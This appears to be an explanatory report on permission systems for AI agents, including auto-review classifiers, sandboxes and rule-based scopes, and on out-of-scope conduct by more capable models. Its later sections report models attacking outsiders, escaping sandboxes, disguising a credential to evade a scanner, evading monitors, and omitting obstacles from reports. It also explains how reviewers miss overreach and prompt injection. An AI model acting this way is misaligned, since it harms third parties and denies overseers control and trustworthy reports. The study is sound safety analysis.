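- **Higher stakes.** If a restore fails or the shop takes on a much larger customer, the owner recalculates *L*. She may have to withdraw a permission although the agent has done nothing wrong.

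### Deciding when *q* and *L* are uncertain

The owner will rarely know *q* or *L* precisely, and a formula can make guesses look like measurements. Someone who wants to allow an action can always justify it with a low enough estimate of the loss. Writing down the estimates before seeing the test results makes this harder, but doesn't make the estimates more precise.

Many decisions don't require precise estimates. Suppose the owner thinks an action will do harm between once in 100 and once in 10,000 times, and that each harm would cost $10 to $40. Even on the worst of these assumptions, a reviewer who catches 89% of harmful actions would prevent about $0.36 of expected loss per action, which is less than the cost of a prompt. The owner should therefore allow the action without refining the estimates.

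A good reviewer also makes it less important to estimate the harm rate accurately. In the $50,000 example with an 89% catch rate, asking is the best choice for any harm rate between 1 in 89,000 and about 1 in 280, a more than 300-fold range. With a 13.6% catch rate, asking is best only between 1 in 13,600 and about 1 in 2,200. A user with a weak reviewer can easily make the wrong choice if her estimate is off by a factor of ten.

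Horvitz notes that users can also set thresholds directly, without calculating utilities, and LookOut let them do so. Any threshold still implies assumptions about the underlying values, and working these out can expose a mistake. If the owner wants the agent to ask about every purchase above $50, then with *c* = $0.50 and *d* = 0.136 she is acting as if about 7% of purchases would be harmful. If she believes the figure is 1 in 1,000, her threshold should be about $3,700. She may still prefer $50 for a reason other than preventing harm, such as wanting to know what the firm is buying.

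*L* is particularly hard to estimate from experience because, as Pan and colleagues point out, most agent failures do little damage and a few are catastrophic. Suppose 99 in 100 failures cost $10 and the other costs $100,000. The average loss is about $1,010, but a firm that has seen 20 failures has an 82% chance of having seen only $10 losses, which would lead it to underestimate the average a hundredfold. For actions that could go badly wrong, the owner should base the decision on the worst plausible loss or, better still, set a limit she can enforce. For example, if the agent's account contains only $300, she knows the most it can spend, even if she never finds out how often it would waste money.

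## Can an automated reviewer replace the user's approval?

A user with a good reviewer can safely permit more. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automated reviewer stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the people did, but those commands were plainly dangerous. In ordinary work, a reviewer often has to decide whether the user agreed to an action, and automated reviewers are much worse at that.

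### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a tool call passes through up to four steps, which Anthropic set out in March 2026.

1. The program applies fixed rules. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run at once, and so does anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode sets aside very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the review.
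2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. Anthropic's reasoning is that users can inspect such edits through version control.
3. The automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier, judges everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services. It first gives a bare yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it wants to block, it looks at the same material again and reasons in writing before deciding.
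4. If the second check also rejects the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. An unattended run has nobody to ask, so it stops.

The classifier checks whether an action is harmful and whether the user authorised it. More than 20 default rules describe harms, such as destroying data or switching off logging. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode should block this, because the user never named that job and it might belong to a colleague.

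### Why the reviewer doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. An agent about to delete a branch might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion, and a classifier that read this claim might accept it.

Anthropic also removes tool results from the classifier's input, because an attacker's instructions would arrive in them. If a file contains instructions to post passwords to a website, the classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for this. A separate scanner checks tool results for such instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

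Anthropic tested two other versions of the classifier. One also read the agent's messages and the tool results, and it caught less overreach. The other read only the tool calls, and it missed the least overreach but blocked actions the user had plainly requested. The version Anthropic chose doesn't read tool results, so if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job through a search or made the name up.

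### Error rates

Anthropic published these results for the two checks in March.

| Test | Error | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Overreach missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Attempt missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check cuts the number of wrongly blocked actions from about 850 in 10,000 to 40, but it also lets through some overreaching actions that the fast filter had stopped.

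The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic would need roughly 600 cases to estimate the rate to within three percentage points, and such cases are scarce because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to record it. Anthropic took the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for the classifier to detect too.

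In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's stored history. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

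Anthropic reported results from outside tests in August. The classifier missed 12% of attacks written by Apollo Research, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded.

### Ambiguous requests

An independent evaluation in April focused on consent. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine server maintenance, such as cleaning up branches or restarting a service. Each request has a clear purpose but leaves unclear what the agent may touch, how far the effects may spread, or how risky the action is. In response to these requests, Claude Code in auto mode took 253 actions that changed something.

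Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The table combines the paper's percentages with counts from besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, and the remaining figures were calculated by subtraction.

| | Overreach blocked | Overreach allowed | Harmless blocked | Harmless allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
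| 160 actions the classifier judged | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| 93 edits inside the project | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |

The classifier blocked 30% of the overreaching actions it reviewed and 32% of the harmless ones, so on these requests it did no better than blocking at random. The requests probably lacked the information it needed. If a user asks an agent to restart "the service" and there are three, no reviewer can tell from the request which one she meant. A careful assistant would ask her, but according to Anthropic, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

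A better classifier also wouldn't have prevented the other 51 misses, because those edits were never sent to it. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that records the system's state. Version control can restore the file, but another program may already have read the edited version and deleted something. A user can prevent such misses with a rule that forbids edits to these files.

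As Ji and colleagues point out, the 81% and 17% miss rates don't contradict each other, because AmPermBench deliberately uses ambiguous requests. A user who names exact targets should get a rate much closer to 17%. The 81% should also be treated with caution because a Claude Opus model labelled the actions, with human checks, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier and moved it to a newer model.

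### From option to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan. Anthropic then still recommended using it in isolated environments. It opened the mode to all users on 10 July, and on 14 August made it the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. By September, Anthropic did not list isolation as a requirement for auto mode, and described a sandbox as an extra layer of defence.

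Enterprise plans and API keys kept Manual as their default for longer. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, sessions in a terminal or in VS Code start in auto mode on every plan and through every cloud provider, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, where they start in Manual. Scripted runs in recent versions also start in Manual. Administrators can turn auto mode off, and users who had already chosen another default keep it unless they accept an offer to switch. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps on the same three plans.

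The mode went from an experiment for isolated environments to the default in under five months. Anthropic still warns in its documentation that the mode "does not guarantee safety". It also advises users to review sensitive operations by hand, but a new user now has to know about this advice and switch modes to follow it.

### Review at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's Codex also has an automated reviewer, but the agent works without review inside a sandbox. It has to ask for anything outside, such as network access or a file in another folder, and in Auto-review mode a second agent answers in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval.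 The reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected 7. After four of the rejections the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

As with human reviewers, a 99% approval rate doesn't show how many harmful requests get through. OpenAI's reviewer rejected 90.3% of overreaching requests in artificial cases. This rate isn't comparable with the 83% caught by Anthropic's classifier, because Anthropic used real cases and OpenAI's reviewer judges only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues say that red-teaming, in which people or models try to defeat a system, found cases where the reviewer could be misled. They don't expect such a system to provide firm guarantees.

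The two companies also give their reviewers different information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and the tools' output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can therefore check where a job number came from, which Anthropic's classifier can't, but it is also exposed to the agent's arguments and to any text an attacker has planted. Neither company has published a test that varies only what the reviewer reads, apart from Anthropic's finding that its classifier did worse with the extra text.

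Codex's sandbox limits harm outside the sandbox even when the reviewer makes a mistake. But the agent can still ruin the only copy of a file it is allowed to edit, and that edit doesn't go to the reviewer. Claude Code users can also combine auto mode with a sandbox, although the sandbox isn't on by default.

### Rules and earlier approvals

Ordinary software can enforce some limits, such as sandboxes and written rules, without a model's judgement. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets an agent read only files in the project folder. A program can check every request against that rule and always reach the same answer. A model deciding whether reading a system file is relevant to fixing a web app must guess at the user's setup and risk tolerance.

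But someone has to write the rules. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems for user-level permissions. Twelve required little effort from the user, 11 defined their rules formally, and 12 enforced them without relying on a model, but none did all three. Automatically generated rules are also incomplete, covering about 71% of what was needed in one system that Wang and colleagues cite. Users who write their own rules often leave the difficult cases open, as Yan's participants did by choosing "ask". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* concludes that a rule helps only if it settles a decision in advance.

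*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a research system that avoids much of this work by turning each approval into a limited rule. If an agent asks to search for prices in a sales folder, the user can allow searches in that folder, and ConLeash then permits similar searches there without asking. If the agent later tries to search the user's whole home folder, ConLeash asks again. An ordinary "always allow" button would have approved both searches, because it covers the tool's use in any folder.

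To compare calls, ConLeash describes each one by four properties:

φ = ⟨where the data come from, where they go, how sensitive they are, what the call does⟩.

A call may run if it stays within some earlier approval on all four properties (φ ⊑ φ′, where φ′ is the earlier approval). A call that reads from the same folder but sends the data to an outside address fails on the second property. Users can also ban actions in advance, such as sending project files to outsiders, and no later approval overrides these bans.

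On 984 recorded traces that its developers assembled, ConLeash let through 98.3% of harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond an earlier approval. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls, or 95.5%. These rates aren't comparable with the classifier's 83%, because ConLeash only has to detect that a call exceeds what the user approved, while the classifier has to decide whether she would approve it. When ConLeash flags a call, a person still has to answer the prompt, and may answer it badly.

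In a study with 16 participants, 15 preferred ConLeash to ordinary prompts, and all 16 said they trusted it more than approval by a model. They gave standing permission 3.5 times as often when they could limit its scope. That should reduce the number of prompts, but a short study of 16 people can't show whether users would still choose sensible limits after months of use.

Each arrangement asks something different of the user and fails in a different way.

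| Arrangement | What decides | What the user has to do | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | A model, after some fixed rules | State the request precisely | Risky actions that resemble what she asked for, and edits inside the project |
| Codex Auto-review | A sandbox, then a model at its edge | Set sensible boundaries | Damage inside the sandbox |
| Sandbox alone | Software | Configure what the agent can reach | Damage inside the sandbox |
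| Written rules | Software | Foresee what needs a rule | Cases that nobody foresaw |
| ConLeash | Software, based on earlier approvals | Choose a scope when it asks | Harm within a scope she set too wide |

Except for the sandbox, all of these judge an action before it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) instead proposes a reviewer that considers a command's consequences and rolls back whatever it blocks. This could help with commands whose effects are hard to tell from their text, but a rollback can't undo a leak, as with YoloFS.

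*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes customers who combine several of these approaches. Anthropic chose them to promote auto mode, so they are unlikely to be typical, but they don't rely on the classifier alone. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands outright. A manager at Garner Health has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto turns auto mode off and checks each tool call himself when he works on live infrastructure.

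### What decides under auto mode

Auto mode permits or blocks an action based on a classifier's assessment of it, not directly on the agent's test record. The same classifier and rules apply to a model that has completed 300 migrations without a failure and to one that has failed half of them.

How much harm gets through still depends on the agent's record. Suppose two agents each take 100,000 actions, and the classifier has the error rates from March. The first agent overreaches once in 1,000 actions and the second once in 100,000.

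| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions attempted | 100 | 1 |
| Overreaching actions that get through | 17 | 0.17 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 83 | 0.83 |
| Harmless actions blocked | About 400 | About 400 |

The second agent is much safer, but the reviewer wrongly blocks just as many of its actions, and only about one block in 480 is justified. A company with good test results could use them to write narrow rules exempting well-tested actions from review, and to forbid actions the agent has done badly. Auto mode doesn't make these adjustments itself.

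The user now has to trust the reviewer instead of the agent, and her experience is a poor guide to the reviewer's reliability too. She sees the actions that the classifier blocks and can judge whether it was right, but the harmful actions it allows look like all the others. She therefore learns about false alarms from daily use, but very little about the catch rate. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier works. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block, so false alarms alone could account for the figure. To measure the catch rate, a company would have to replay known overreach in a sandbox, or audit a random sample of the actions that the classifier allowed.

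The user's wording matters more under this design because the classifier treats her messages as the source of permission. *Ajar* (2026) tested this by instructing Claude to make particular tool calls. When the instructions came in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call presented to it. Someone who types "do whatever it takes to get the tests passing" may therefore be granting more permission than she realises. Since August, Anthropic has had a category of actions that the classifier should refuse even if the user requests them, such as sending secrets to an outside address. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

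### Opacity

A reviewer's decisions are hard to predict. Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code, so *Ajar* had to test it from inside Claude Code. A model can also judge the same action differently at different times. Michael and Roesner found a worse problem in the Claude chatbot in May and June. Claude sometimes used a tool without asking, for instance to create an email draft, even though they had set the tool to "Needs approval". They found no way to prevent this except by blocking the tool entirely.

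Claude Code is more open than that, because users can switch auto mode off, print its default rules and add their own, and the agent receives a reason for each block. Codex goes further and publishes its reviewer's policy and code. A company can therefore see what the reviewer is supposed to do, but it has to test the reviewer to learn how often it does so. Human reviewers need testing too, and they may also answer differently when tired. A firm limit, such as never touching the customer database, still belongs in a rule or a sandbox, which enforces it the same way every time.

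### Shared blind spots

Wang and colleagues object that using one language model to guard another is circular, since whatever fools the agent may also fool its reviewer. In Claude Code, the agent and the reviewer are normally both Claude models. The default reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5, and if it is unavailable, the agent's own model may do the review instead.

Anthropic's main reply is that the agent and the classifier read different inputs. Text planted in a web page can mislead the agent, but it reaches the classifier only through the actions the agent then takes. OpenAI adds that its reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run, whereas the agent is under pressure to finish the job and may treat the need for approval as an obstacle.

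These measures help against persuasion and planted text, but less when both models misunderstand the user in the same way. The 17% already includes such shared mistakes, because it comes from overreach that Claude itself attempted. But that figure applies only to the models Anthropic tested. A new agent might overreach less often but in ways its reviewer is more likely to approve, so a company should retest the pair whenever either model changes.

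A reviewer from another company might share fewer of the agent's blind spots. Recent versions of Claude Code let users choose the classifier's model, and *Shall We Approve?* ran auto mode with one of OpenAI's models as the classifier. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so whether this solves the problem has to be measured. OpenAI also warns that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model can write requests that look harmless.

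Wang and colleagues conclude that human participation remains indispensable, partly because a user's intentions can only come from the user. AmPermBench supports them on that point. Wang and colleagues also found that no product relied on a model alone, but this is weaker evidence now that a model reviews actions by default in Claude Code. Asking for approval also reveals nothing about a user's intentions if she clicks "allow" without reading. Users probably help most by answering a clear question about what they meant, but they can't do that when they are prompted for every command or when a reviewer guesses.

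### A vendor judging its own product

Anthropic designed auto mode, ran most of the tests, and benefits if people let Claude work longer. According to Vorwerck, Claude now runs nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Anthropic also chose to compare auto mode with the average person who clicks through prompts. That standard is easy to beat, and beating it is only weak evidence that auto mode would do better than a careful engineer working on a live database.

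To its credit, Anthropic published the 17% miss rate and the reason for it, which a company interested only in promotion would have left out. It also brought in outside testers. Apollo Research kept some of its attacks secret, and after the changes the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence that the classifier improved against artificial attacks, though Anthropic says the 7% miss rate shouldn't be read as the rate in real use.

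The zero successes in 720 attempts are weaker evidence about the reviewer than they look. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, there were only about 72 independent trials, and the rule of three puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 4%. The reviewer also had almost nothing to stop, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. With every check turned off, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models.

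Willison had asked for more independent confirmation, but a later result counted against auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that on 26 August a researcher named Rehberger published attacks that got past auto mode in three or four runs out of five. Five runs are far too few to estimate the attacks' success rate, but they show that it isn't zero. A company that wants to know how auto mode would perform on its own work can collect its own cases of overreach, as Anthropic did with its 52, and see how many the reviewer stops. The figures from Anthropic, Rehberger and AmPermBench can't replace this test, because their cases were chosen to answer different questions.

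## What changes as agents become more capable?

When a company moves its agent to a newer model, retesting will usually show that the agent completes more tasks. The company still won't know whether the agent stays within its permissions, and a permission that was safe with the old model may have become dangerous.

### Ability, reliability and scope

Capability is what an agent can do, reliability is how often it does it correctly, and compliance is whether it stays within what the user authorised. Suppose an agent has to migrate a database, but its account lacks the necessary rights. It finds an administrator's password in a settings file, uses it, and completes the migration correctly. Most benchmarks would count this as a success, although nobody authorised the agent to use the password. A weaker agent that missed the password would have failed the task but stayed within what the user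 authorised.

*ScopeBench* (2026) measures capability and compliance separately for agents that test the security of computer systems. A contract sets the boundary for this work by specifying which systems the agent may attack, and a mistake harms the owner of any other system. The models' capability scores ranged from 12.2% to 81.1%. When they could reach the goal only by crossing the boundary, they crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of attempts. An evaluation that checks only whether the agent reached the goal would give it credit even if it crossed the boundary to get there.

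### The September test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test of compliance after several agents attacked real targets during cybersecurity evaluations. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes simulated security challenges, each with instructions that named a target as in scope. AISI measured how often the agent instead targeted simulated outsiders, such as the maintainers of open-source software. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people depend on, so it can harm many people unconnected with the exercise.

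AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

Part of the increase may come from greater skill. The share of runs with a completed attack equals the share with an attempt multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all, the results would be much the same as those observed. Astra would then stay within its scope as often as Sol, but do far more damage when it went outside it. AISI also found that Astra carried out several kinds of unsanctioned attack activity at a higher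 rate than Sol, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 29.2% is probably higher than the 12% because one of AISI's two sets of scenarios contained only the ten, out of 100, in which the model had most often gone out of scope. A user can therefore prevent most such overreach with a clear instruction, but 0.4% is still a high rate for an action that could harm thousands of strangers.

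Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A developer who sets up a script to answer an agent's questions overnight may unknowingly grant it permissions.

### From the test to ordinary use

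AISI measured the 29.2% on difficult tasks on which earlier attempts had failed, with internet access that appeared to be on by accident and nobody available to answer questions, so it doesn't estimate how often Astra exceeds its instructions in ordinary work. The result suggests that Astra will sometimes attack outsiders under that pressure, but this is uncertain because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and was sometimes right. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, real systems are in less danger than the test suggests. In earlier incidents, however, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope.

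OpenAI's own tests reverse the ranking of the two models. The first row of the table comes from AISI and the others from OpenAI.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked a planted service outside the assigned target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
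| Tried to get past a refusal by Codex's automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Received a severe misconduct flag in simulated office coding | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The results can all be correct, because an agent may respect one kind of limit and ignore another. A company that wants to know whether an agent will respect the limits on its customer database has to test those limits. OpenAI warns that the zero in the second row covers only two planted services and doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit.

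The last row is the closest to ordinary use. OpenAI ran both models through the kind of simulation that Williams and colleagues had used, on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitoring model flagged actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a user asked for a helper that would run every hour to fix failing code checks, and Astra gave the helper access to every available action and turned off approval for all of them.

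Astra's rate is about one flag in 1,600 tasks, so a company with 10,000 similar tasks a month should expect about six flags a month. The true number of cases could be higher, since the monitor may miss some. People also tend to give a better agent more to do. If the company doubles its tasks because Astra is more useful, it will have roughly as many severe cases as it had with Sol, even though the rate has halved.

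### The same permission with a stronger agent

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. The agents started with a network connection but no login credentials, and had to take control of the company's research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

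The test was easier than an attack on a real company would be. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching for intruders, and a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start. But the comparison between models is still informative. Network access lets an agent that gives up when a login fails use only what is open, while the same access may let an agent that can find unknown flaws reach everything connected to the network.

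In the rule for allowing an action, the loss *L* depends on the agent as well as the action. Suppose an old agent causes harm in 1 of 1,000 uses of a permission and can do at most $1,000 of damage each time. A new agent causes harm in only 1 of 4,000 uses but can do up to $50,000 of damage. If each harm causes the maximum damage, the expected loss per use rises from $1 to $12.50, so the user may need to tighten the permission even though the new agent causes harm a quarter as often.

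Such changes can happen faster than scheduled reviews allow for. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI test on recently disclosed browser flaws, in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. None of the models tested could break into a fully protected target, however. OpenAI released the two models less than three months apart, so a permission that expires after three months could outlast the model it was meant for. A new release is therefore a better occasion for a review than a fixed date.

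OpenAI bases some of its restrictions on a model's capability. In September, it set out the safeguards it requires for models with Astra's cyber abilities, even those with a good record of conduct. The safeguards have to cover both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

### Permissions that rest on isolation

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous agents had breached its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. Such an evaluation can let agents attack freely only because they are supposed to be isolated from anything of value. When the isolation failed, the agents still had instructions to attack and could now reach a real company's systems.

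Isolation can also fail without an agent breaking out. Anthropic found four incidents involving Claude models in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. AISI also had an incident in July, during 122 runs of seven models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 documented actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools. OpenAI notes that the instructions named several systems as out of scope but didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet.

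A user who grants wide permissions inside a sandbox should therefore include the chance *s* that the isolation fails. The average loss from a harmful action is then

*L* = (1 − *s*)*L*ᵢₙ + *sL*ₒᵤₜ,

where *L*ᵢₙ is the loss if the harm stays inside and *L*ₒᵤₜ the loss if it gets out. If these are $10 and $1 million, and the isolation fails one time in 1,000, the average is about $1,010. Almost all of it comes from the rare failure. The value of *s* also depends on the agent, because a gap in a sandbox often does no harm until something looks for it. Years without an escape by weaker agents are poor evidence about a stronger one.

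### Approving steps and overseeing whole tasks

Long tasks give an agent more chances to find such gaps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub.

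In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that scored them. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and continued. OpenAI concluded that a sequence of actions can lead to something nobody would approve even when each step looks acceptable.

Repeated attempts also make an agent more likely to get past a good reviewer. Suppose a reviewer stops 89% of harmful attempts, the share Anthropic's reviewer caught in its experiment with planted commands. If an agent makes ten attempts at the same goal, and the reviewer's decisions are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.89¹⁰, or 31%. Ending the session after three refusals in a row helps, but the chance that at least one of the first three attempts gets through is still 30%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an agent that learns from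 each refusal will succeed more often than these figures suggest.

Alternatively, the user can approve a single plan before work starts and set limits on the outcome, such as which systems may change and where results may go. But a plan can't list obstacles that the agent hasn't met yet. In the GitHub case, a plan to improve the result and post it to Slack would have looked fine. A plan is more useful if it also covers what the agent should do when it meets an obstacle, for instance by requiring it to stop and report when it lacks access.

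A second model can then monitor the work as it develops. OpenAI's monitor reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, though OpenAI gives no rates. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But one of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the agent was allowed to stop, and it did nothing only because it timed out, so its low severity reflects luck more than the quality of the monitor.

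Monitors of this kind rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. OpenAI's tests suggest that monitors could usually detect highly destructive actions without the reasoning. Subtler misconduct, such as deliberately doing poor work, is much harder to recognise from actions alone.

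A user also cannot count on the agent to explain afterwards what it did. AISI questioned several models in its study of the July incident, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than any other model.

Users can limit the damage from problems not caught by the plan or the monitor if they can interrupt an agent and undo its actions. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a user who looks at the log each morning might check it only once or twice before the run ends. IT Brief UK carries advice to watch agents in real time so that someone can stop an out-of-scope action as it happens. Users can undo only what they control. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but several participants in the benchmark had already seen it, and later record-setting entries built on it.

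### Two models that OpenAI held back

OpenAI paused internal use of the long-running model after these failures. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, added the monitor, and gave users a clearer view of the model's work before restoring limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The episode supports testing agents on real work with few users and a way to stop them, because OpenAI's earlier evaluations had missed these failures.

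In late September, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Neither reason concerns ability. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

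GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November with tighter default limits on security work and a central system, Control Room, that monitors the models' tasks inside OpenAI and can stop them. OpenAI acknowledges that the limits hinder some legitimate research. The second of September's problems remains. GPT-6.2 Astra leaves obstacles it met out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra does, which matters more than a few points on a coding benchmark to a user who reads only the closing report. OpenAI says it is still investigating the cause.

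### Should a good record earn more autonomy?

Anthropic argues that users give agents less autonomy than the models can handle. OpenAI favours starting a new model with limited access and expanding that access only after problems seen in use have led to better tests and safeguards. Both treat experience in use as a basis for granting agents more freedom. On this view, evidence from real work is the best available, and ignoring it would leave a well-tested agent under the same restrictions as an untested one.

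The opposing view is that good conduct under observation is weak evidence about a very capable agent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he sees similar alignment scores from one model to the next as losing ground. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, concluded more narrowly that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort.

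How much this weakens a record depends on how often the agent notices that someone is watching. Suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it notices, which happens in a share *r* of trials, and misbehaves in a share *m* of the rest. Each trial then has a chance (1 − *r*)*m* of exposing it, and by the rule of three an evaluator needs about

3/((1 − *r*)*m*)

trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With *m* = 1%, that is 300 trials if the agent never notices, 600 if it notices half the time, and 30,000 if it notices 99% of the time. If it always notices, no number is enough.

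If Astra were aware of being observed only when it said so, evaluators would need about twice as many trials, which is manageable. The stronger claim that good conduct is nearly useless as evidence holds only if an agent almost always notices it is being observed, mostly without saying so, and behaves differently as a result. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course. Nobody has shown that this is true of current models, or that awareness accounts for most of their good behaviour.

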